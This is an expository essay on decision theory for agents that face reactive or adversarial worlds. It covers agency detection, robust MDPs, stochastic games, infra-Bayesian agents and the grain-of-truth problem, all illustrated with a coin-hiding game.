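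In another experiment with four arms, the arms with higher average rewards had less variable rewards. The arm with the highest average was the best choice when the world was indifferent, but when the world was friendly enough, an arm with a lower average and more variable rewards became a better choice, because the world could shift that arm's rewards more easily.

### Whether the world would act differently if its actions had different effects

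A world can react to the agent's policy without containing another agent. Suppose a machine reads the agent's program and drops the coin down one of two tubes, using Ortega and Legg's formula with $\beta=-2$. Someone then crosses the tubes, so coins that would have landed in box 1 land in box 2, and vice versa. The machine keeps applying the same formula, which now mostly helps the agent. A hider who wanted the agent to miss and knew about the crossed tubes would switch tubes.

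*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse goes right. If the experimenters make the cheese more likely to be on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't change its shape when someone widens the pipe.

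The experimenters can also find out what the mouse is after. They make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and then change how slippery the ice is. The mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, so its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such comparisons into an algorithm that uses the results of experiments on a set of variables to label some of the variables as decisions and others as goals.

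This test and the bandit test can give opposite answers. The machine with the tubes reacts to the opener's policy but isn't an agent by this definition. The hider who moves the coin whenever the effort is below 0.8 pays no attention to the opener's policy, so she would count as indifferent. But she would stop moving the coin if doing so no longer benefited her, so she is an agent.

The result of the test also depends on where the tester draws the system's boundary. A thermostat fails by itself, because it keeps switching the heater on in a cold room even after someone has rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that most programs that have finished learning aren't agents, though the processes that trained them are.

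In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether someone could consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs about a hidden state, updated by Bayes' rule as signals arrive, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and some goal. This test ignores how the system came about, and the beliefs needn't be true. A frozen program can pass if it updates its internal states correctly while it runs.

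*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that if an agent is any system that does whatever is best for some goal, even the rock qualifies, because anything it does is best for a goal that every outcome satisfies equally. The paper therefore requires a "non-trivial" agent to behave differently in at least two settings. It also shows that what counts as an agent depends on the level of description. For example, some learning programs consist of a part that acts and a part that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but a model can correctly describe the two together as one agent pursuing reward.

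*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) begins with a system in which no part has been labeled an agent. An observer marks off two parts, disturbs each at random, and records how the other responds. As with empowerment and plasticity, influence in both directions isn't enough to identify an agent, because agency also depends on features such as how lopsided, lasting and selective the influence is.

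The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues has been proven to give the right answer only under strong assumptions. Agents must respond in the best way to every change, and the experimenters must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Each agent must also have its own goals. When a person and a robot share one goal, the algorithm labels them as a single agent. It can also mistake an effect for a decision if the experimenters leave out the variable where the decision was made. In the coin game, someone who recorded the coin's location but not the hider's move might conclude that the coin chose its own location.

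### The limits of a finite record

A weak reaction is hard to tell from luck. With $\beta=-0.05$, an agent that predictably opens each box half the time earns 0.488 per round instead of 0.5. This gap reaches twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation in the average) only after about 6,700 rounds. However many rounds the agent plays, some nonzero values of $\beta$ are too close to 0 for it to distinguish from 0.

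Strong reactions soon become obvious, but the evidence never amounts to proof. Suppose a referee secretly tosses a coin before each round to decide which box the agent will open, and in twenty rounds the hider always uses the other box. A hider with no information about the tosses would do this with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so it would be reasonable to look for a leak. But a hider following a list drawn up in advance could still have avoided the agent's box every time by chance, and we can't rule this out from the twenty rounds alone.

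The calculation is this simple only because the referee's tosses are independent of everything else. Without them, the agent has to compare rounds from different times, and the hider may have changed in between. Ortega and Legg note that estimating $\beta$ from past rounds takes extra assumptions, for example that the world's attitude stays the same. If the hider's habits happened to change on the day the agent adopted a new policy, the record would look the same as if the hider had read the policy.

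Testing for agency needs even more data, because each observation in the test is a policy. To see whether the hider's policy changed when someone crossed the tubes, the experimenters must estimate it before the crossing and again after she has had time to learn. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a policy exactly would take infinitely many games. The experimenters can also try only some of the possible changes, so a machine with a stored response to each of those would pass the test but fail on a change they hadn't tried.

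No number of rounds without a reaction can show that a world is indifferent to the agent's policy. A hider who reads the agent's program might hide the coin in box 1 with probability 0.4 for a thousand rounds, and start exploiting what she knows only when the coin is worth more.

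## Worlds with choices of their own: sets of transition probabilities and stochastic games

An agent that can't rule out such a hider can still plan for her if it knows the limits on what she can do. Suppose it knows only that the probability $p$ of the coin being in box 1 is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7. It has no probability distribution over the values in this range, and the hider may use any of them for any reason. The range is an uncertainty set, a set of transition probabilities any of which the world may use.

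The world now has alternatives within the model, as the agent always did. The modeller also needs a rule for which member of the set the agent should plan for, because the set alone doesn't determine which box the agent should open.

### Worst case, best case and equilibrium

Let $V(\pi,P)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ when the world uses the transition probabilities $P$. An MDP maximises this over $\pi$ with $P$ fixed. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ instead, and the agent looks for the policy that does best in its own worst case:

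$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;V(\pi,P).$$

In the coin game, an agent that opens box 1 with probability $q$ earns $qp+(1-q)(1-p)$ on average, which equals $0.5+2(q-0.5)(p-0.5)$. The worst $p$ is 0.3 when $q$ is above 0.5 and 0.7 when $q$ is below 0.5, so the agent is sure of earning at least $0.5-0.4\,|q-0.5|$ on average. Always opening the same box guarantees an average of 0.3, and choosing the box by tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.5.

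Randomising still brings no benefit against any single value of $p$. It can help against a range of values because the coin has to be in one of the boxes, so the hider can't make both boxes bad at once. The benefit disappears if the whole range lies on one side of 0.5. With $p$ between 0.3 and 0.45, for example, always opening box 2 guarantees 0.55.

In 2018 Alberto Metelli and colleagues introduced the opposite case, the configurable MDP, in which someone can adjust the world to suit the agent. A racing team does this when it tunes a car to its driver. Policy and world then work towards the same end:

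$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\;V(\pi,P).$$

The largest value in the coin game is 0.7, which the agent gets either by always opening box 1 while $p$ is 0.7 or by always opening box 2 while $p$ is 0.3. One person who controls both sides can pick either combination. Two people who choose separately could each aim for 0.7 and end up with 0.3, because one had box 1 in mind and the other box 2. Ortega and Legg's reaction parameter describes a range of worlds, from one that minimizes the agent's value to one that maximizes it.

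Neither rule lets the hider want anything of her own. A stochastic game does. In each state both players act, their joint action sets the odds of the next state, and each player receives a separate reward. If the agent follows $\pi$ and the hider follows $\sigma$, their expected rewards are $V_1(\pi,\sigma)$ and $V_2(\pi,\sigma)$. Instead of a maximum, the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a pair of policies $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ that neither player can improve on alone:

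$$V_1(\pi^*,\sigma^*)\ge V_1(\pi,\sigma^*)\quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi^*,\sigma^*)\ge V_2(\pi^*,\sigma)\quad\text{for all }\pi,\sigma.$$

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, for two players with exactly opposed rewards. He showed that each state then has a definite value $v(s)$, which satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_{x}\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r_{a,b}(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{a,b}(s,s')\,v(s')\Big],$$

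where $x$ and $y$ are the odds with which the two players choose their actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$. Without the minimum over $y$, this would be the ordinary equation for an MDP.

Now suppose the hider may use any $p$ from 0 to 1. She earns 1 when the agent misses, and an extra 0.2 whenever she uses box 1, because it is closer to her. In equilibrium, the agent opens box 1 with probability 0.6 and the hider uses each box half the time. She earns 0.6 from either box and the agent earns 0.5 from either box, so neither can gain by changing policy. A fair toss would also earn the agent 0.5, but it would not be an equilibrium policy. The hider would earn 0.7 from box 1 and 0.5 from box 2, so she would always use box 1, and the agent would then do better to open it every time. The agent therefore has to know what the hider wants to find its own equilibrium policy.

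If the hider wants the coin found and has no favourite box, the game has three equilibria. Both players can always use box 1, both can always use box 2, or both can pick a box at random with equal probability. The third earns them only 0.5 on average, but neither can do better by changing policy alone. Maximising jointly over both policies would exclude this third equilibrium.

### What the hider knows when she sets the odds

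A robust MDP is in effect a game, since a world that minimises the agent's reward behaves like a second player, usually called "nature", whose reward is the agent's loss. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) apply this reading to robust POMDPs, where the agent doesn't see the full state. Earlier methods had produced different values for the same robust POMDP, and Bovy and colleagues trace the differences to unstated assumptions about when nature moves and what it can still change later.

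In one round of the coin game with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the order of play has these effects:

| When the hider sets $p$ | The most the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| First, and the agent learns $p$ before choosing | 0.5 |
| First, and the agent doesn't learn $p$ | 0.5 |
| After reading the agent's policy, but before its coin toss | 0.5 |
| After seeing which box the agent will open | 0.3 |

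In the first row, the hider does best to set $p=0.5$, which makes the agent's knowledge useless. The first three values are equal because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that in a game like this it doesn't matter who reveals a policy first, as long as both may randomise. If the agent couldn't randomise, revealing its policy first would reduce its guarantee to 0.3.

The last row is different because the toss protects the agent only while its result is secret. Bovy and colleagues give an example with the same structure and values as a coin game in which $p$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and the coin is worth 300. If the agent moves first and nature sees the action, the value is 30. If nature moves first, the value is 150, and the agent does best by choosing each of its two actions half the time. Simultaneous moves count as nature moving first, because the agent doesn't see nature's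 choice.

The shape of the uncertainty set can have a similar effect to the order of play. A set is rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. The honest hider's set isn't rectangular, because making the coin less likely to be in box 1 makes it more likely to be in box 2. The trick cabinet, which places the coin only after the agent chooses, could have a rectangular set, with any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 of finding the coin in whichever box the agent opens. Against the cabinet, the agent can guarantee only 0.3, and picking a box at random doesn't help. Many methods for robust MDPs assume rectangular sets because this makes the best policy easier to compute. A modeller who makes this assumption about an honest hider treats her as if she could place the coin after the agent chooses.

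### Choosing once or every round

If the game lasts several rounds, the hider may have to keep the same $p$ throughout, or she may be able to change it each round. Suppose there are two rounds. In the first, the agent picks a box at random, with equal probability, and then sees where the coin was. In the second, it opens the box where the coin was. If $p$ is 0.7 in both rounds, the agent's second choice succeeds with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, so its average success rate over the two rounds is 0.54. The average is the same if $p$ stays at 0.3, and it is lowest, at 0.5, if $p$ stays at 0.5.

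A hider who can change $p$ does much better against this policy. She knows the agent will return to the box where it last saw the coin, so in the second round she gives that box a probability of only 0.3. The agent then averages 0.4. It should instead choose each box with probability 0.5 in both rounds when it plays against her.

The best guarantee is 0.5 per round whether $p$ is fixed or can change, since a hider who must fix $p$ can set it to 0.5. But the agent can learn from past rounds at no risk only if $p$ is fixed. Otherwise, the hider may drop the habit the agent has learned as soon as it matters.

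Bovy and colleagues use "stickiness" for the degree to which nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones, and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented propeller blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, which is full stickiness. Wind changes over time, so the probability of drifting may differ at every step, which is zero stickiness. An intermediate case is a town that tries out different positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones and eventually settles on one, so that the drone's chance of being detected can vary at first and then becomes fixed.

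Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that full and zero stickiness give the same value in a robust MDP with rectangular sets, when the horizon is finite or the agent discounts later rewards. The agent can then play its best policy without memory, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice when the same state and action recur. Bovy and colleagues show that the two values can differ when the agent doesn't see the full state. In their example, the agent's best policy is the same in both cases, but its value is $66\tfrac{2}{3}$ when nature commits at the start and $65\tfrac{1}{2}$ when nature can wait and use what it has observed.

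Bovy and colleagues also give a general translation of robust POMDPs into stochastic games. Each game state contains the state of the original problem and a list of the odds that nature has already committed to. The agent acts, nature picks odds consistent with the list, and chance selects the next state. Every policy in the robust POMDP matches one in the game with the same value. They use this translation to prove that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of steps, so the agent always has a best worst-case policy. They leave open whether this holds for an endless game with discounting.

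### One world from a list

A multi-environment MDP is a simple case in which the world chooses once. It has one set of states and actions but several tables of transition probabilities. One table applies for the whole run, and the agent sees the state but not which table applies. In the coin game, the tables might include one for a hider with $p=0.3$ and another for a hider with $p=0.7$.

Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, compare two readings of this model. On the universal reading, an adversary picks the table, so a policy's value is its result under the worst table. On the prior reading, the table is drawn at random with known probabilities, and a policy's value is its average result.

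Their example is a game with a deck of two types of card, one twice as common as the other. The player wins by guessing which is more common, and may draw cards before guessing. Suppose the player initially assigns probability 3/4 to type 2 being more common. Drawing a card of type 2 raises this to 6/7, and drawing one of type 1 lowers it to 3/5. With unlimited draws, the player can bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired on either reading, but can't reach 1, because any finite sample may be misleading. If the player must guess after one draw, the best policy is to name the type just drawn. This wins with probability 2/3 on the universal reading, and also on the prior reading if both decks are equally likely.

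Bordais and Raskin prove that this agreement is no accident. The universal value is always the lowest prior value that any starting odds can produce:

$$\text{universal value}=\inf_{b}\;\text{prior value}(b),$$

where $b$ ranges over all probability distributions on the list. Their theorem covers games where the agent tries to maximise its chance of meeting a long-run goal, such as reaching a winning state. The proof again uses the minimax theorem, with the adversary choosing odds for the tables instead of a single table. It also gives a practical method. Small changes in $b$ can change the prior value only slightly, so a program can approximate the worst case by solving the problem for a fine enough grid of starting odds.

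The same equality holds in one round of the coin game. If the agent assigns probability $b$ to the hider with $p=0.7$, the coin is in box 1 with probability $0.3+0.4b$. The agent's best expected reward is the larger of $0.3+0.4b$ and $0.7-0.4b$. This reward is lowest at $b=0.5$, where it equals 0.5. So the worst case has the same value as an ordinary problem with $b$ fixed at 0.5.

But those odds don't determine what the agent should do. At $b=0.5$, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, including always opening box 1, which guarantees only 0.3. The agent has a reason to toss a coin if it plans for the worse hider, but not if it averages over the two.

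### Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and supra-MDPs

A single set is a blunt way to describe what an agent knows, because the agent may be confident about some parts of the world and have no idea about others. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision, to handle such cases. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about the world, and each hypothesis supplies odds for everything the agent might observe. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explains that an infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior, but each of its hypotheses is a whole set of probability distributions. If hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i$ and set $\mathcal{U}_i$, the agent maximises

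$$\sum_i w_i\,\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_i}V(\pi,P).$$

It averages over hypotheses and plans for the worst case within each one. The sets are convex, meaning any mixture of two distributions in a set is also in that set.

Kosoy's example of a partial hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, which leaves the odd-numbered bits unspecified. A similar hypothesis for the coin game is that the hider always uses box 1 in every tenth round and may do anything in the other nine. The agent can open box 1 in every tenth round and choose a box by tossing a fair coin in the others, which guarantees an average of 0.55 over ten rounds.

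A Bayesian agent could assign probabilities to the other nine rounds too, but Kosoy objects that it can only use probabilities it is able to compute. The agent is therefore certain that the world follows some law simple enough for it to compute. This is false if the world contains something at least as complex as the agent, such as a second agent trying to predict the first. That case leads to the grain-of-truth problem. The partial hypothesis can be true however complex the other nine rounds are.

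*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of online articles, applies this idea to MDPs. In a supra-MDP, each state and action has a convex set of distributions over next states, instead of a single distribution. In the series' example, a conservation group looks after a population of Sumatran tigers, and each year it either pays for anti-poaching patrols or spends the money elsewhere. With patrols, the probability of local extinction within the year is 0.06. Without them, the probability depends on how well connected the tigers' territories are, which is hard to measure and changes over time. The group's best estimate is 0.2 if connectivity is 25% and 0.08 if it is 50%, so the model allows any probability between 0.08 and 0.2.

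Suppose that losing the tigers would cost 100, patrols cost 10, and only one year matters. With patrols, the expected cost is $10+0.06\times100=16$. Without them, it is between 8 and 20. A group that plans for the worst case pays for patrols, since 16 is less than 20. A group that treats every probability in the range as equally likely does not, since it expects doing nothing to cost 14.

A *copolicy*, the theory's term for the world's side of the interaction, is a rule that picks one of the allowed distributions after every history and action. The allowed set depends only on the current state and action, but the choice from it may depend on the whole history. An ordinary MDP has exactly one copolicy, because each of its sets contains a single distribution.

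Every supra-MDP is also a stochastic game with opposed rewards. The second player, whom infra-Bayesians call Murphy after Murphy's law, sees the state and the agent's action, then picks a distribution from the allowed set. Chance draws the next state from that distribution. With a finite number of steps, the agent can find its best policy by working backwards from the end. If $L(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a)$ is the allowed set, the cost $C_n(s)$ of being in state $s$ at step $n$ is

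$$C_n(s)=\min_a\Big(L(s,a)+\max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\theta}\big[C_{n+1}(s')\big]\Big).$$

An endless game with discounting has a best policy that depends only on the present state, as an ordinary MDP does. Learning methods also carry over from MDPs to unknown games.

Murphy moves after the agent, so this model fits the trick cabinet better than the honest hider. If the states are "found" and "missed", and each action leads to "found" with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent can guarantee only a 0.3 probability of "found". To represent the honest hider, the model must make the coin's location a hidden state that she fixes before the agent acts. This gives a supra-POMDP, in which the agent can again guarantee 0.5 by choosing its action with a fair toss.

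The sets can represent details that the modeller has left out, rather than anybody's choice. Suppose the hider has two moods, with $p$ equal to 0.3 in one and 0.7 in the other, and the full MDP has fixed odds for how her mood changes. A modeller who doesn't want to track moods can merge them into one state and allow every $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can guarantee in the full MDP anything it can guarantee in this coarser model.

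### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

An agent that plans for the worst case can make a plan, learn something it fully expected to learn, and then want to abandon the plan. Ordinary Bayesian planning avoids this problem.

Suppose $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and a referee secretly tosses a fair coin. The agent can bet on heads, which pays 1 if the coin landed heads, or take a certain 0.4. Before the agent decides, the referee announces whether her toss matches the hider's box. Heads matches box 1 and tails matches box 2. Before the announcement, a plan to bet on heads whatever she says is worth exactly 0.5, because the coin is fair. But the probability of heads becomes $p$ if she announces a match and $1-p$ if she announces no match, and either could be as low as 0.3. An agent that updates every distribution in its set and then chooses by the worst one will take the 0.4 after either announcement,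 although it knew in advance that it would hear one or the other.

The agent has forgotten that no single $p$ is bad for the bet after both announcements. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by carrying forward what the plan would have earned if the evidence had been different. For each $p$, the plan's share of reward from the "no match" branch is $0.5(1-p)$. After hearing "match", the agent adds this amount to the value of each option:

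| Option after "match" | Value for a given $p$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$ | 0.5 |
| Take the certain 0.4 | $0.5\times0.4+0.5(1-p)$ | 0.35, at $p=0.7$ |

The agent now keeps to the bet. To do this, it has to store two numbers with each probability distribution in its set. One is a scale, which records how probable the evidence was, and the other is an added constant, which records the value from the branches that didn't happen.

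Kosoy also applies the worst-case rule to Newcomb's problem. The agent's hypothesis lets the predictor write down any prediction, but gives the agent infinite reward if the prediction is false. This hypothesis is consistent with everything the agent will see, because a perfect predictor is never wrong. A false prediction can't be the worst case, so the agent plans as if the prediction will match its choice, and takes only the closed box. In a later version, an empty set of distributions replaces the infinite reward. The empty set stands for an impossible event, and the minimum over it is infinite by convention.

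The method requires some chance that a wrong prediction will be exposed. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the small one after seeing the large one full. If it wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees that box full, so nothing shows that the prediction was false. Kosoy accepts that the theory doesn't handle this case.

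### Testing an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for small problems in which the agent repeatedly faces the same decision. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary hypothesis instead of a set, and its choices and rewards in four two-armed bandits exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

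In their next bandit, the probability of getting a reward of 1 was between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. An unknown process could change both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Choosing by coin toss would not help here, because both arms, unlike the two boxes, can be at their worst at the same time. The agent would stay with the second arm even if the first had given more reward for a long time, since the process might lower the first arm's probability once the agent switched.

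Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the allowed region. Some of these Bayesian agents chose the first arm and risked earning 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak comparison. A Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed probabilities as equally likely would also choose the second arm. They argue that the ranges alone determine the infra-Bayesian agent's choice, while the Bayesian agent's choice also depends on a prior that the ranges don't supply.

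Another experiment used a version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, where the closed box holds 10 or nothing and the open one holds 1. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Its success seems to come from comparing whole policies, not from caution.

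The most informative experiment used a bandit with a trap. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In "safe" worlds there was nothing more to it. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000 each time the agent chose it. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary odds for which arm paid more, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had odds for both. Regret here is the expected reward an agent lost compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true world:

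| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action that looked best. Others used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. This hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

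The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made it choose the worse arm almost every time, and its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent.

The comparison also depends on how wrong the prior is. The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe per choice. That chance lowers the arm's expected reward by 10 per choice, so an agent that gives risky worlds a probability of $b$ expects $0.7-10b$ from it. This is less than the 0.3 expected from the other arm once $b$ exceeds 0.04. A Bayesian agent that initially gave a trap a 10% probability would therefore have avoided that arm too. The experiment shows the danger of being confidently wrong about a catastrophe, but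 many ordinary priors would also have kept the agent safe.

### Whether caution makes an enemy of the world

A hider who may choose any $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7 may want the agent to fail, but she may also be helpful or indifferent. An agent that follows the worst-case rule ignores these possibilities and can lose the benefit of a helpful hider. As with Ortega and Legg's friendly bandit, a fair toss earns 0.5 however helpful the hider is, so the agent is guaranteed 0.5 but can't earn more.

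Kosoy concedes in the AXRP interview that infra-Bayesianism is "sort of pessimistic", and that an agent using it in effect imagines it is playing a zero-sum game. The agent plays optimally if the game really is zero-sum, but in other games it may be protecting itself against a player who would rather cooperate.

Taken literally, the rule can also seem absurd, because in the worst case a person might have a fatal stroke within seconds, and people don't plan their days on that assumption. Infra-Bayesians reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It can give weight to a hypothesis that puts a low limit on the chance of a stroke, and learn from experience that this hypothesis holds. A hypothesis under which every action turns out equally badly has no effect on the decision, because it lowers the value of all policies by the same amount. A hypothesis that predicts disaster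 can still matter if a few actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, would still have some value.

The coin game shows how a prior over sets limits caution. Suppose the agent gives weight $w$ to the hypothesis that the hider favours box 1, with $p$ between 0.6 and 0.7, and weight $1-w$ to the original range of 0.3 to 0.7. Always opening box 1 guarantees 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second, for a weighted average of $0.3+0.3w$. Choosing a box by a fair toss still earns 0.5, so the agent should always open box 1 once $w$ exceeds two thirds. Even then, it plans for the least favourable value under the first hypothesis, $p=0.6$.

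Another defence of the rule is that it doesn't require believing in an enemy. It identifies how much reward an agent can be sure of, which is the same whether the range comes from malice, ignorance or a coarse model. Planning for the best case provides no such assurance, since an agent that hoped for 0.7 and always opened box 1 could earn 0.3.

This is a good argument for the rule when an agent needs a guarantee, but an agent might instead want to minimise its largest possible regret. In the bandit of Aryal and colleagues with a range for each arm, always choosing the second arm risks a regret of 0.3 per round, since the first arm might pay 0.7 while the second pays 0.4. Choosing the first arm with probability 3/8 reduces the largest possible regret to about 0.19, but also lowers the guarantee from 0.4 to about 0.36. In the coin game, both rules lead to a fair toss.

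None of these rules uses the hider's own reasons. If the agent knows what the hider wants, it can replace the range with a stochastic game, in which she opposes the agent only where their interests conflict. If it doesn't know, under the worst-case rule she is treated as wanting to minimise its reward, which usually determines what she does. Against an agent that opens box 1 more than half the time, she must set $p$ to 0.3, so she has no more choice in the solution than the hider whose odds the modeller fixed at 0.4. But if the agent chooses by a fair toss, every $p$ is equally bad for it, and the rule doesn't determine which one she uses.

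## When the other agent predicts back

A hider who can run the agent's deterministic rule before each round always knows which box to avoid, so the agent never finds the coin. The hider can also defeat forecasts that give probabilities. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers an agent that uses any method to forecast the next move from past rounds. If the agent in the coin game forecasts the probability that the coin will be in box 1, the hider can compute the same probability. She uses box 1 if it is 0.5 or less and box 2 otherwise, so the forecast is wrong by at least 0.5 in every round. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that any list of endless sequences of 0s and 1s leaves some sequence out. Cantor constructed a missing sequence by changing each digit on the list's diagonal, just as the hider reads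 each forecast and does the opposite.

The agent can still protect its earnings by choosing a box with a fair toss, although its forecast remains wrong in every round.

A hider who fears that the agent can predict her has the same defence. If she chooses each box with probability 0.5, independently each round, her moves are statistically indistinguishable from flips of a fair coin. An agent that assigns each box a probability of 0.5 has the right odds and can learn nothing more from past rounds. Its uncertainty comes from her strategy, so a better model of her would not remove it.

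Unlike a fair coin toss, the hider responds when the payoffs change. Suppose that finding the coin in box 1 starts to pay the agent 2 instead of 1, and that the hider loses whatever the agent gains. A device that places the coin by a fair toss would still use each box half the time, so the agent could open box 1 every time and average 1 per round. The hider would put the coin in box 1 only one round in three. Opening either box would then earn the agent an average of 2/3 per round, so it couldn't exploit her choices by favoring one box.

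### Whether an opponent is just an uncertain event

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player needs no special theory for opponents. The player should assign probabilities to what the opponent will do, as for any uncertain event, and then take the action with the highest expected reward. An equilibrium matters only if the player thinks the opponent will play it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, adopt this approach and raise two objections to using equilibria to choose actions. A game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what a player should do if they expect others to depart from it.

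John Harsanyi replied that this ignores the player's knowledge that the opponent is also reasoning about the player. Suppose the agent gives box 2 a probability of 0.6 and so decides to open it. A rational hider who expects a rational agent can work this out, and she would then use box 1. So 0.6 is not a reasonable probability for a hider of this kind, though it may be reasonable for a careless one. In this game, 0.5 is the only probability that the same reasoning doesn't rule out.

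The disagreement depends on whether the agent has good reason to think that the hider is rational and expects the agent to be rational too. Someone who has watched an opponent favour "rock" in many games of rock-paper-scissors has better reason to play "paper" than to mix the three moves evenly. But Harsanyi's objection still applies to an agent that picks its odds without considering what the hider would do if she knew them.

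Robert Aumann combined parts of both views in 1987 by assigning probabilities to everything, including the players' own actions. In his model, a state of the world specifies what every player does and knows, including the one making the decision. All the players start with the same probabilities for the states. Aumann proved that if every player does what is best given their information in every state, the probabilities of their joint actions form a correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of play in which a player who knows only their own part has no reason to depart from it. In the coin game with opposed interests, the only such pattern gives each of the four combinations of boxes a probability of 1/4. If the hider wants the agent to succeed, another pattern has both of them use box 1 half the time and box 2 half the time, as if they were following a shared signal.

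Players who maximise expected utility given their own probabilities reach an equilibrium, but only because Aumann assumes they share a prior, which Kadane and Larkey did not. His model also conflicts with the thesis that agents assign no probabilities to their own acts while deciding. Aumann defended it by saying that the probabilities describe the game from outside, and that in any given state each player knows what they are doing.

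### The grain of truth

The choice of prior would matter less if players could start with different beliefs and correct them by learning. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that they can under certain conditions. The players repeat one game forever and see each other's past actions. Each knows its own payoffs but not necessarily the others', updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Each player's beliefs must also be compatible with what the others really do. The simplest way to meet this condition is to give the others' true policies some positive probability, however small, which is called a grain of truth. Each player then learns to predict how the game will continue, and play eventually comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

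For a single learner, the condition looks mild. Suppose the agent thinks the hider always uses box 1, always uses box 2, or tosses a fair coin each round, and gives each possibility a probability of one third. If the coin is in box 1 for the first $n$ rounds, the probability that it always will be is

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+(1/3)\,2^{-n}}=\frac{1}{1+2^{-n}},$$

which is already 0.97 after five rounds.

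A problem arises when both players learn. In Nachbar's matching pennies example, both players have beliefs like these. In the coin game version, the opener's natural policy is to note where the coin is in the first round and open that box in every later round. The hider's natural policy is to note which box the opener tries first and hide the coin in the other box from then on. Neither policy is among the three that the other player considers possible.

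Suppose the coin starts in box 1 and the opener tries box 2. In the second round the opener switches to box 1, and the hider, expecting box 2 again, leaves the coin in box 1. From this round on, the opener finds it every time. The hider has seen the opener try box 2 and then box 1, which rules out both constant policies, so she is certain that the opener is choosing at random with equal odds. She believes that both boxes are equally good and that she is extraordinarily unlucky. She updates correctly and chooses optimally by her own beliefs, yet she never learns to predict the opener.

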